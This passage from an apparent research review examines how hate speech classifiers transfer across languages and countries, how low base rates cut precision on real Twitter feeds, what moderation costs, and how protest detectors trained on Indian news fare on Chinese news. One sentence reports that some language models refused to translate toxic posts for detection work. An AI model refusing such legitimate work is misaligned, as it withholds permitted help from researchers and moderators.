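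Matching local training is still impressive, but scarce local data may partly explain it. Hindi had 4,171 training posts, Malay 3,403 and Persian 2,060, whereas Urdu, Indonesian and Arabic had about 9,000 each. Bengali is the strongest case, because it had as many training posts as Urdu and the models trained on each language still tied. Shared spelling can't explain the result either, because the Urdu posts are in Latin letters.

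From the matrix, Bokaei and colleagues picked out five groups of languages that transfer better among themselves than to the rest:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

They then checked three possible explanations against the 182 pairs of different languages. Linguistic similarity, computed from databases of grammatical and family features, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the transfer score. Overlap in the posts' years had a correlation of 0.35. The difference in the amount of hateful training data had a correlation of −0.19, so pairs with more unequal amounts did slightly worse.

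A rank correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking (0.46² = 0.21). It is also less statistically significant than it looks, because the pairs aren't independent: each language appears in 26 of the 182. The four European languages are related, their posts cover the same years, and all four datasets come from collections that Tonneau and colleagues assembled, so we can't tell from these data which of those similarities matters.

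### Why more languages can make a model worse

Bokaei and colleagues trained models on all the foreign languages together, first using all their data and then using 2,000 posts from each language. They also trained one model per cluster.

| Target language | Own language only | All 14, everything | All 14, equal shares | Own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
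| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| German | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |

The larger languages' greater share of the training data may explain most of the loss for Hindi, because giving each language an equal share recovered eight of the twelve lost points. It doesn't explain the loss for Persian. With equal shares, the training data still contained 2,000 of the 2,060 Persian posts, but the score was 13 points lower than with the Persian posts alone, so the posts in other languages must have caused the drop.

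The most likely reason is that the labels conflict. For example, the Persian dataset counts attacks on people's political beliefs, social class and appearance as hate, while the Hindi dataset defines hate by ethnicity, religion, origin and similar traits and gives other hostile posts separate labels. With 2,000 Persian posts among 28,000, the model apparently learns a compromise, although it can tell Persian from Hindi and could in principle learn a separate rule for each language. A cluster has fewer conflicting labels and more similar posts, so the extra data help more than they hurt.

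The paper's text reports an average gain of 5.62 points from clusters, but the gains in its results table average 2.9. The three-point gain for Persian amounts to about seven posts in a test set of 230. Bokaei and colleagues also chose the clusters by looking at the same matrix and test sets, so the gains confirm the pattern only on the data used to find it.

They also trained models on all but one language in a cluster and tested them on the language left out. A model trained on English, French and Spanish reportedly scored 93 on German, three points more than a model trained on German. It's hard to see how adding French and Spanish could help that much, since training on English alone gave a score of 69. The check also uses lower baselines for Hindi and Bengali (80 and 70) than the main results (85 and 79). I would not rely on this check until someone has repeated it.

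Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture partly explains the clusters. The Arabic model caught Persian posts about religious hypocrisy, and Indonesian and Malay posts use the same animal insults. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they inspected examples and did not measure culture. Differences between the datasets could produce the same pattern. For instance, the Urdu posts are full of open slurs and direct attacks, which would make them good training data for detecting blunt hate in any nearby language.

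### Explicit and implicit hate

Detection of blunt hate transfers even between distant languages. A model trained on Persian recognised a French post that told a "filthy race" to die. The post's hostility is in common words like "die" and "filthy", which have equivalents in every language, appear often in the encoder's training data, and are hostile in much the same combinations everywhere.

Implicit hate depends on background knowledge that the words don't contain. Bokaei and colleagues found that a model trained on Spanish detected crude insults against Chinese feminists but had difficulty with a remark that the Yang family had ruined a Tang emperor's reputation. Chinese readers know the story of the emperor's favourite consort and can recognise the remark as a jibe at women. Translated into Spanish, it is a harmless sentence about history, so a model that represents its literal meaning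 perfectly will still mislabel it.

Coded terms cause the same difficulty. The Spanish model also had trouble with another post that mentioned "little pinks", a Chinese nickname for online nationalists, and nothing in Spanish training posts connects the colour with nationalism. Sarcastic posts may even use friendly words. The Urdu model often missed sarcastic Bengali posts that the Bengali model classified correctly.

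A model trained on Korean did much better on the Chinese posts, including the subtle ones. The reason could be shared culture, or just that the Korean dataset contains more arguments about feminism. These examples are hand-picked, so they show how transfer fails but not how often.

The ability to detect slurs doesn't always transfer between languages, even though slurs are explicit. Montariol and colleagues tested their models on HateCheck, a set of short cases each written to check one known difficulty. On slurs, models trained on another language scored lower than models trained on the target language, by 15 points for hate against immigrants and 17 for misogyny. These gaps were larger than on any other type of case. A slur may exist in only one language, while insults made of ordinary words have counterparts in others.

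Newer models seem to have learned many of the slurs. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adds similar tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese to an earlier set for Singapore's languages. Most models did well on threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They did worst on counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful statement to condemn it, and also struggled with negated hate. Both kinds of post are harmless but contain hateful words, so the mistake resembles the one with the Italian exclamation.

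### Translating or prompting instead

Translation could prevent some of these errors. A good translator would turn the Italian exclamation into "how the hell", which an English classifier is unlikely to mistake for misogyny. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, compared translating text into English before classifying it with classifying the original text directly. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had not been trained on similar data, but in only three of seven when it had.

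The advantage of translation grew with its quality and with the amount of text available in the language, so translation helps least where labels are scarcest. Some language models also refused to translate toxic posts, though further training on translation largely removed the refusals. Sarcasm is likely to remain difficult. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English, left it out of its tests because translation often loses the meaning.

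Prompting a language model requires neither labels nor a translator. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) compared four open language models with two encoders fine-tuned on local labels in eight languages. The table shows the best macro-F1 of each approach for five of the languages.

| Language | Real posts, fine-tuned | Real posts, prompted | HateCheck, fine-tuned | HateCheck, prompted |
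|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 83 | 69 | 68 | 87 |
| German | 80 | 78 | 74 | 90 |
| Hindi | 59 | 55 | 25 | 66 |
| Portuguese | 73 | 74 | 59 | 87 |
| French | 52 | 56 | 27 | 85 |

Fine-tuned models scored higher than prompted ones on real posts in five of the eight languages, but lower on HateCheck in all seven languages it covers. The encoders with very low HateCheck scores had probably learned to label almost nothing as hateful, because only 11% of the French posts and 12% of the Hindi posts were hateful, compared with about 70% of HateCheck's cases. A model that labels nearly everything harmless would score about 25 on HateCheck. Real posts also contain local references that written test cases mostly lack, which favours models trained on local data.

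The prompted scores overstate how well prompting works, because each is the best result from many prompts, and the best prompt differed between languages. Some of these prompts also included up to five labelled examples. Even so, fine-tuning overtook prompting with only 100 to 200 labelled posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German.

Bokaei and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify their test posts without giving it any examples. It scored 67 on Hindi and 55 on Persian, far below the 85 for transfer from Urdu to Hindi and the 80 for transfer from Arabic to Persian. On French it scored 77, about level with the 78 for transfer from English, and on German it scored 75, compared with 69 for transfer. Transfer from a well-chosen source language therefore sometimes worked better than a larger model, but a developer without local labels can't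 be sure which source to choose.

### Larger models, dialects and mixed languages

More recent models do better, even without fine-tuning. In the tests by Ng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had the highest F1 in all eight language varieties, ranging from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. On a second set of cases, which a language model wrote in a more colloquial style, its score fell to 77 in Thai and 82 in Indonesian. Some of that drop may come from errors in the test cases, since only 72% of a checked sample met the quality criteria.

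Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned nine open models, and two of their results concern transfer between countries that share a language. Training on ordinary English posts from Twitter and Gab improved seven of the nine models on Singlish, Singapore's local English, but training on Mandarin posts from mainland Chinese platforms made seven of the nine worse on Singapore's Mandarin tests. Gemma gained 12 points in Singlish and lost 12 in Mandarin. The Mandarin tests include deliberately disguised spellings, which the researchers suspect were rare in the training posts.

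A model's answer can also depend on the language in which it reads a post. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had each of five language models classify about 4,500 posts, mostly in Urdu, then translate them into English and classify the translations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their label for 16% to 18% of the posts, and two small open models changed theirs for 27% and 32%. The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts as harmful in English but normal in the original.

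These figures measure inconsistency, not error, because the model may have mislabeled the translation rather than the original. They also depend on the translator. On a smaller sample, the three larger models changed 12% to 15% of their labels with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with a weaker system.

Many people mix languages within a sentence, and the source data and a translator may both fail to cover this. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) fine-tuned mBERT on English and tested it on 3,017 posts in English, in a Tamil–English mix and in Tamil. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a human.

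| Version of the same posts | Sent to a human | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Tamil–English mix | 29.7% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Tamil | 63.7% | 6.0% | 0.9% |

The mixed version changed the decision for 27% of the posts. For example, the system allowed the statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group in English but flagged it in the mixed version. The system let through the fewest hateful posts in Tamil, but that is because it passed nearly two thirds of the posts to a human.

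A program generated the mixed posts, so the numbers might differ for posts that people mixed themselves. mBERT is also an old encoder. The mixing affected MetaHateBERT, another detector in the study, more strongly, raising the share of harmless posts it flagged from 3% to 44%.

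## How rare hate speech is in each country, and what that does to accuracy

Many of the test sets in the language experiments were about half hateful. On an ordinary day on Twitter, fewer than one tweet in a hundred is hateful, and hateful tweets are more than five times as common in French as in Portuguese. A classifier that looks excellent on a balanced test set can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a real feed. It can also be far less precise in one country than in another, even if it distinguishes hateful posts from harmless ones equally well in both.

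### Precision at different base rates

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of all posts, the classifier correctly flags a share πr, because it catches r of the hateful ones. It wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f. Precision is therefore:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In HateDay, a dataset of random tweets from 2022, 1.7% of tweets from India and 0.2% of tweets from Kenya were hate speech. Suppose a classifier is run on 100,000 tweets from each country, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% in both.

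| | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 1,700 | 200 |
| Hateful tweets flagged | 1,360 | 160 |
| Other tweets | 98,300 | 99,800 |
| Other tweets flagged | 1,966 | 1,996 |
| Precision | 41% | 7% |

The number of false alarms is almost the same. Precision is lower in Kenya only because there is less hate to find.

Written as odds, the formula separates what depends on the country from what depends on the classifier:

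precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f

Recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 2% in both countries, so r/f is 40. The base-rate odds are 8.6 times lower in Kenya, so the false positive rate there must fall to about 0.23% to give the same precision at the same recall. Raising the threshold is not enough, because that would also lower recall.

The 1.7% for India is doubtful because, in a larger sample from the same day, the same paper reports 167 hateful tweets among 30,000 from India, or 0.56%. At that rate, precision in India is 18%, and a false positive rate of about 0.7% would be enough to match that precision in Kenya. The argument is the same, but the gap between the two countries is much smaller than it is with the original figure.

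### One day of Twitter

HateDay contains 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from all public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They cover eight languages and four countries where people mostly tweet in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. HateDay then tested Perspective and popular open-source classifiers on the tweets. Average precision was 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on functional tests.

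The larger sample comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*. They drew 30,000 random tweets for each language and country from the same day and labelled them under Twitter's own hate policy. They tested Perspective's identity attack score and, for each language, up to five of the open classifiers most downloaded as of August 2024. They found five for English, only one each for Turkish, Indonesian and Portuguese, and none made for Kenya. The table gives the average precision of the best classifier in each sample.

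| Sample | Hateful tweets | Base rate | Average precision | Multiple of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% | 51 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% | 4 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% | 87 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% | 32 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% | 49 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% | 57 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% | 65 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% | 197 |
| India | 167 | 0.56% | 28% | 50 |
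| Kenya | 59 | 0.20% | 10% | 51 |
| United States | 52 | 0.17% | 7% | 40 |
| Nigeria | 51 | 0.17% | 5% | 29 |

The last column divides average precision by the base rate, which is roughly the average precision of a random ranking. Perspective was the best classifier in every country except the United States. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same tweets to choose the best classifier and to calculate its score.

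At these rates, a user who reads 200 tweets a day in a single language would see about 1.2 hateful tweets a day in French and one every five days in Portuguese. The true rates may be slightly higher, because the collection missed tweets that Twitter removed in their first ten minutes.

Base rates this low are also sensitive to labeling errors. If the annotators had wrongly marked one harmless tweet in a thousand as hateful, they would have added 30 tweets to a sample of 30,000, about half the total number of hateful tweets in English. The first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, which should have removed many such mistakes. The rate also depends on how hate speech is defined. An earlier estimate for American Twitter was about 0.5%, three times the rate in the table.

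### How much of the fall is arithmetic

The base rate alone could explain much of the drop from 87.2% to 9.4%, without any decline in the classifiers' ability to recognise hate.

The functional tests come from *HateCheck* and *Multilingual HateCheck*. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote *HateCheck* (2020) to test 29 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have, which they chose from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. Many of the harmless cases are near-copies of hateful ones. For instance, the test for hate expressed with profanity has a counterpart that uses profanity without attacking anyone's identity.

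About 70% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so a random ranking of them would have an average precision of about 70%. A random ranking of HateDay's tweets would score well under 1%. The 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore only about 17 points better than chance, while the 9.4% on HateDay's real tweets is many times better.

The classifier from the first example, with its recall of 80% and false positive rate of 2%, shows how large the effect can be:

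| Where it is used | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 70% | 99% |
| A typical English academic dataset | 31% | 95% |
| Average of the eight languages | 0.29% | 11% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Correcting the 87.2% is harder, because average precision combines precision at many thresholds and only the combined figure is published. But lowering the base rate from 70% to 0.29% divides the odds that a flagged case is hateful by about 790. With no other change, an average precision of 87.2% could fall to as little as 1%. The classifiers did better than that on real tweets, perhaps because most tweets are about everyday subjects and are much easier to dismiss than HateCheck's non-hateful cases, which closely resemble hateful ones.

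The headline comparison is still a useful warning for anyone who buys a classifier on its benchmark score, since a moderator has to work with the 9.4%. But the comparison isn't evidence that the classifiers recognise hate less well on Twitter than in the tests.

Differences between languages are easier to interpret because some of the samples have almost the same base rate. French and Turkish tweets are hateful about equally often, so the base rate can't explain why the best French score is 31% and the best Turkish score is 2%. Portuguese scores 21% and Indonesian 8% at nearly identical base rates, although these samples contain only 32 and 37 hateful tweets. The gap between German (12%) and Arabic (8%) is much smaller. These comparisons support the researchers' conclusion that detection is particularly poor outside European languages, and Turkish is by far the clearest case.

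Perspective's average precision is 28% in India and 10% in Kenya, but hate speech is also almost three times as common in India. Kenya's average precision is 51 times what a random ranking would score, and India's is 50 times. Dividing by the base rate in this way is a crude correction, however, because no score can exceed 100%. Under the odds formula, Kenya's 10% would rise to at most 24% if hate speech were as common there as in India, which is slightly below India's 28%. Which country ranks higher therefore depends on the correction, and I would not conclude from these data that Perspective works better in India.

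A better classifier can have lower precision if it is used where hate speech is rarer. Suppose the Kenyan classifier had the same recall as the Indian one but wrongly flagged only 1% of tweets without hate speech, half the Indian rate. Its precision would be 14%, compared with 18% in India.

### Insults, quotations and the wrong targets

Tonneau and colleagues examined the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets in each sample to see what the false alarms were. On average, 38% of these tweets were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms included tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, and tweets that would be hateful only in some contexts or with a small change of spelling.

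If only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, even a perfect ranking has to fill about two fifths of the top 0.5% with non-hateful tweets. But a perfect ranking would put all the hateful tweets first, and here offensive tweets often outnumbered the hateful ones.

Ordinary insults cause so many false alarms because they are much more common than hate speech. In a random sample of Nigerian tweets, 1.6% were offensive and 0.16% hateful. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten of the offensive tweets as hateful would produce as many false alarms as there are hateful tweets, even if it made no mistakes on the other 98%. HateCheck includes harmless profanity, but most of its test cases are hateful, so it can't measure how a classifier performs when insults outnumber hate ten to one.

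Explaining the distinction to a more capable model didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model from OpenAI, a definition of hate speech and told it to classify merely offensive posts as non-hateful. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. At a base rate of 0.29% and a recall of 80%, a model has to leave 99.76% of non-hateful tweets unflagged for half of its flags to be right. GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so current models may do better, but they would have to meet the same requirement.

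The academic datasets also differ from real feeds in which groups the hate targets. HateDay compared how often hate targets each group in the datasets and in random tweets, and found a correlation of 0.76. That is fairly high, so researchers are broadly studying the right groups, but a classifier can still have too few training examples of hate against a group that people often attack where it is used. In the 2026 samples, hate about race, ethnicity or national origin was most common, followed by hate about gender.

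HERDPhobia, a Nigerian dataset that covers only hate against Fulani herdsmen, is an extreme case of the mismatch. A classifier trained on it did badly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. Collecting tweets by keyword search narrows a dataset in a similar way. In the random Nigerian sample, 94% of the hateful tweets contained none of the keywords the researchers had compiled from hate speech lexicons and lists of targeted groups.

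### Why a Nigerian classifier won, and then lost

The Nigerian sample comes from *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria and had 35,976 of them labelled. The four annotators came from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups and followed detailed written guidelines. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 90% of them. This is consistent with the experiment on annotation paradigms, in which detailed rules raised agreement.

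To build the dataset's training set, the researchers first labelled 1,607 tweets found with keywords. They trained a classifier on these, labelled 100 of the tweets it scored highest, added them to the training set and repeated the process 25 times. One test set has 30,000 random tweets, and the other has about 2,000 tweets that various classifiers had scored highly. Half of the high-scoring tweets were hateful. The table gives average precision on both test sets.

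| Model | Labels used for training | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 60% | 3.1% |
| Perspective | Jigsaw's own | 60% | 4.3% |
| XLM-T | HateXplain (United States) | 52% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T | HERDPhobia (Nigeria) | 69% | 3.3% |
| XLM-T | HSCodeMix (Nigeria) | 64% | 1.9% |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 85% | 22.5% |
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 90% | 33.1% |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 89% | 34.0% |

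Within the last column, the tweets and the base rate are the same for every model, so the rarity of hate speech doesn't explain the differences between models. The labels made the biggest difference. The same encoder, XLM-T, scored 0.6% with American labels and 22.5% with NaijaHate's.

One cause was vocabulary. The Hausa for "how are you" contains a word spelled like an American slur for Jews, and the model trained on American posts gave this greeting very high hate scores. *Multilingual HateCheck* would not have caught this mistake, because it doesn't test harmless words that look like slurs. It omits them because most of its languages have no direct equivalent of the English cases.

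Pretraining on more Nigerian text also helped. NaijaXLM-T is an encoder like XLM-T, but with further pretraining on 198 million Nigerian tweets, about as many as XLM-T was trained on from around the world. That raised the score from 22.5% to 33.1%. But BERTweet, which was trained on general English tweets, did equally well. Most Nigerian tweets are in English, and some probably appeared in BERTweet's training text.

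Training on local data was not enough by itself to beat Perspective, since models trained on HERDPhobia and HSCodeMix, two other Nigerian datasets, did no better. Unlike those two, NaijaHate has training labels that cover many targets and come from the same annotators, following the same guidelines, as the test labels.

In HateDay, the NaijaHate classifier again beat Perspective on Nigerian tweets, by 30.9% to 8.6%. It had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike Perspective, it had been trained to apply the definition of hate speech used in the test. The NaijaHate and HateDay datasets share that definition, and several of the same researchers worked on both.

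When Tonneau and colleagues relabelled tweets under Twitter's policy in 2026, the NaijaHate classifier was no longer the best for Nigeria. Perspective performed best of the candidates, but its average precision was only 5%. A likely reason for the change is that the definitions of hate speech cover different groups. NaijaHate includes attacks on people from Nigeria's north, south or east, such as "My hate for northern people keeps growing". The definition that the 2026 study gave to GPT-5.1 lists race, ethnicity, national origin, religion and several other characteristics, but not region within a country. A classifier that had learned to catch regional hate would then rank many tweets highly that no longer count as hate speech.

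This is meaning shift within a single country, and even a single day, because only the rule changed. The sample contains only 51 hateful Nigerian tweets, so chance may have contributed to the reversal. Still, the advantage of a local classifier appears to depend heavily on whether its users want to enforce the definition it was trained on. A platform with a different policy would need to relabel the training tweets.

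### How many tweets people would have to read

If no threshold gives acceptable precision, a platform can use the classifier to choose which posts people review. This works much better than automatic removal because the classifier ranks posts well, even though most of the posts it flags are not hateful. In the 2026 samples, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores.

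For Nigeria, *NaijaHate* estimates that reviewing the top 1% of tweets would catch 60% of the hateful ones. There were about 920,000 Nigerian tweets a day in 2023, so this would mean reading about 9,200 a day, which a small team could do. Roughly one in ten of those would be hateful.

Catching more hateful tweets quickly adds to reviewers' work. To catch 76%, they would have to read 10% of all tweets, or 92,000 a day. The extra 82,800 tweets would contain only about 240 hateful ones, so reviewers would read around 350 tweets for each additional one they found. HateDay similarly found that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets requires people to review at least 10% of all tweets, which is more than 37 million of the 375 million posted on the day it studied.

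If M moderators each review r tweets an hour for h hours a day, and each tweet needs k readers, they can review M × r × h / k tweets a day. Tonneau and colleagues assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight-hour days and three readers per tweet, a cautious number of readers since large platforms often rely on one. Under those assumptions, the Nigerian team would need about 35 people to catch 60% of the hate speech and 345 to catch 76%.

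Platforms can save much of this work by also considering how many people see a tweet. Two thirds of the hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% attracted 80% of the engagement. The researchers therefore simulated a queue that ranked tweets by both hate score and early engagement. For all eight languages together, preventing 80% of the engagement with hate would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue in wages, compared with 16.6% for reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets.

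The exact figures are sensitive to the study's assumptions and methods. An earlier version of the paper, which used different wages and a different ranking formula, among other things, put the two costs at 2.9% and 60.6%. Targeting engagement was much cheaper in both versions. The savings also depend on moderators acting before more people see the tweet.

The cost of moderation varies between languages because of differences in classifier performance as well as in the number of tweets. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hate speech would cost 1.3% of revenue for English, and 0.8% for French and German together. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the remaining cost, even though the researchers assumed hourly wages of $4.53 and $5.88 for those languages, compared with $20 for English. The classifiers rank Arabic and Turkish tweets so poorly that moderators have to read far more of them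 to find the same share of hate speech.

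## Recognising protests and violence in another country's news

A country's protest count includes only protests that a newspaper reported and that a person or program then recognised in the report. Like hate speech classifiers, programs that recognise protests encounter unfamiliar words and a different base rate when they are used in a new country. In the best-known test of this, researchers trained protest detectors on Indian newspapers and ran them on Chinese ones. The scores fell sharply, mostly because the base rate was lower.

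### From a newspaper article to a row in a database

GLOCON's *Methodology and Approach* describes how one protest database is built almost entirely by software. The software first identifies articles that report a protest, then finds the sentences about the protest, and finally marks the words that give the details. In the sentence "In Bangalore, hundreds of workers participated in the rally", the words "participated" and "rally" are triggers, which refer to the event itself. The other marked words give the place and the participants.

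In *Cross-context News Corpus for Protest Events related Knowledge Base Construction*, Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues (2020) measured how errors build up over the pipeline's three steps. They ran several versions of the pipeline on about 200 Indian articles and checked which triggers each version found.

| Steps used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Articles, then words | 0.66 | 0.65 |
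| Articles, then sentences, then words | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Each extra filter removes false triggers but also some real ones. The full pipeline missed 45% of the triggers, even though its training data also came from India. A missed trigger doesn't always mean a missed event, because an article often mentions the same event more than once. But 40% of the protest articles reported two or more separate events, so finding one trigger per article isn't enough to find every event.

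ACLED relies on human researchers, who draw on news, reports from non-governmental organisations and government sources. This avoids many software errors but misses events that no source reported. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that ACLED undercounts events in countries where the media have little access. It also notes that GDELT, a global database compiled by software, misses much local reporting in Africa and Southeast Asia because it relies heavily on English-language news. Some reports also arrive late, so the latest weeks can look calmer than they were. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) examines these delays.

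These gaps carry over into forecasts. Suppose two countries each have 100 protests. In the first, newspapers report 90 and a detector finds 80% of those, leaving 72 on record. In the second, newspapers report 50 and the detector finds 60%, leaving 30. A model trained on these records will predict less than half as many protests in the second country. Testing it on later records from the same source won't reveal the mistake, because those records have the same gaps and a forecast of 30 will count as correct.

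Comparing databases can expose some of the gaps. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy, Lazer and Ramakrishnan, Science, 2016) found that large event databases often disagreed with each other. Databases that agree can still be wrong, since two that depend on the same newspapers can miss the same protest. A stricter test needs articles that people have read and labelled in more than one country.

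### Trained on India, tested on China

ProtestNews, the 2019 competition introduced earlier, was a test of this kind. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues gave the teams 3,429 labelled articles from India for training. They then scored each detector on 686 other Indian articles and 1,800 from English-language newspapers in China, whose labels the teams never saw. According to *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023), the Indian articles came from four large dailies, and those from China came from the People's Daily and South China Morning Post.

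The organisers' baseline, a simple linear classifier, scored 0.83 on the Indian articles and 0.49 on the Chinese ones. The score of the team with the best overall results fell from 0.81 to 0.63. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues concluded that performance drops significantly in the new country.

Checking how much of the drop is due to the base rate requires knowing what the scores measure. They are probably F1 for the protest class alone, although the overview calls them macro-F1, which averages over both classes. A detector that labelled every Chinese article "no protest" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.49, and several teams scored far below that. One team scored 0.02 on Chinese sentences, and it would have had to misclassify nearly every sentence to get a macro-F1 that low. Such low scores are much easier to explain with F1 for the protest class, which is close to zero whenever a detector finds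 hardly any protests.

*Analyzing ELMo and DistilBERT on Socio-political News Classification* (Büyüköz, Hürriyetoğlu and Özgür, 2020) reports that protest articles made up 22% of the Indian test set and 5% of the Chinese one. Only the baseline's F1 is known, so its precision and recall in India are both assumed to be 0.83. The second column shows what the baseline's results in China would be if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

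| Per 1,000 articles | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Protest articles | 220 | 50 |
| Protest articles found | 183 | 42 |
| Other articles | 780 | 950 |
| Other articles flagged | 37 | 46 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

The baseline would therefore have fallen to 0.61 even if it had recognised Chinese protests as well as Indian ones. Only the further drop from 0.61 to 0.49 suggests worse recognition. The same calculation for the seven detectors with the highest average scores gives:

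| Detector | India | China, expected from the base rate | China, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASafaya (best overall) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| PrettyCrocodile | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| LevelUp Research | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Provos_RUG | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GS | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Be-LISI | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Baseline | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Only the baseline scored lower than expected. The expected scores are rough because a detector with an F1 of 0.83 may have unequal precision and recall. With a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.90, the expected score in China would be 0.54, and with the values swapped it would be 0.69. The baseline scored 0.49, which is below this range. The other six may have lost or gained a little, but their scores are no evidence of a large loss.

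The difference in base rates may be partly due to how the articles were sampled. According to the 2020 corpus paper, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues used classifiers to select likely protest articles for several of the Indian batches, but sampled the two Chinese newspapers at random. In the only purely random Indian batch, from the New Indian Express, 10% of the articles reported a protest. The rate was 9% in the People's Daily and 2% in an early batch from the South China Morning Post. A detector could therefore have very different precision on two newspapers from the same country.

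### Better models and harder tasks

Pretrained language models did better than linear classifiers on the Chinese articles. Büyüköz and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small model pretrained on English books and Wikipedia, and a linear classifier like the baseline. DistilBERT's macro-F1 fell from 83.8 in India to 76.8 in China, and the linear classifier's fell from 79 to 64. Assuming again that precision and recall were equal in India, the change in base rate alone would have lowered these scores to about 72 and 67. DistilBERT scored higher than this estimate, and the linear classifier scored slightly lower.

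A likely reason is that the linear classifier ignores any word that doesn't occur in the Indian training articles, while DistilBERT has already learned something about most English words from other text. BERT, a larger model of the same kind, had a macro-F1 of 0.89 for India, 0.82 for China and 0.85 for South Africa after training on the Indian part of the 2020 corpus. The paper doesn't give the base rates of the three test sets, so these scores can't be corrected in the same way.

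ProtestNews also had an extraction task and a sentence task, in which detectors had to find the sentences that mention an event. On the sentence task, the best team's score fell from 0.70 to 0.60 and the baseline's from 0.58 to 0.20, while PrettyCrocodile's barely changed (0.65 and 0.64). The overview doesn't give the share of event sentences in each country, so it is again unclear how much of the change is due to the base rate. A detector can also have high accuracy but miss many of the relevant sentences. In *Using Word Embeddings to Analyze Protests News* (2022), a DistilBERT model classified 88% of the development sentences correctly but found only 58% of those about protests.

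The extraction task gives better evidence that recognition is worse in another country's news. Teams had to mark triggers, participants, places and other details in short passages. Every passage contained an event, so the rarity of protest articles couldn't affect the scores. All five teams did worse on China, by 7 to 14 points, and the best team's score fell from 0.60 to 0.53. Names of places and organisations differ almost completely between the two countries, which may explain part of the drop. But the test on China had only 39 passages, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

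### Local words and local definitions

Many older systems find protest articles by searching for key terms such as "demonstration" and "strike". Some forms of protest in India have local names, such as a "bandh", which is a shutdown of shops and transport, and a "gherao", in which protesters surround an official or a building. The 2020 corpus paper names "bandh" and "idol immersion" as event types that no general list of protest terms covers. Idol immersion is a religious ceremony, so a reader needs to know India to see why it might belong in a database of contentious politics.

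An article can also report a protest in ordinary words, such as a story about a teachers' strike that just describes empty classrooms. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues tried four published lists of key terms on randomly chosen articles, and the best results were a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.80. Each list therefore missed at least one protest article in five. Training and test data collected with such a list would both lack those articles.

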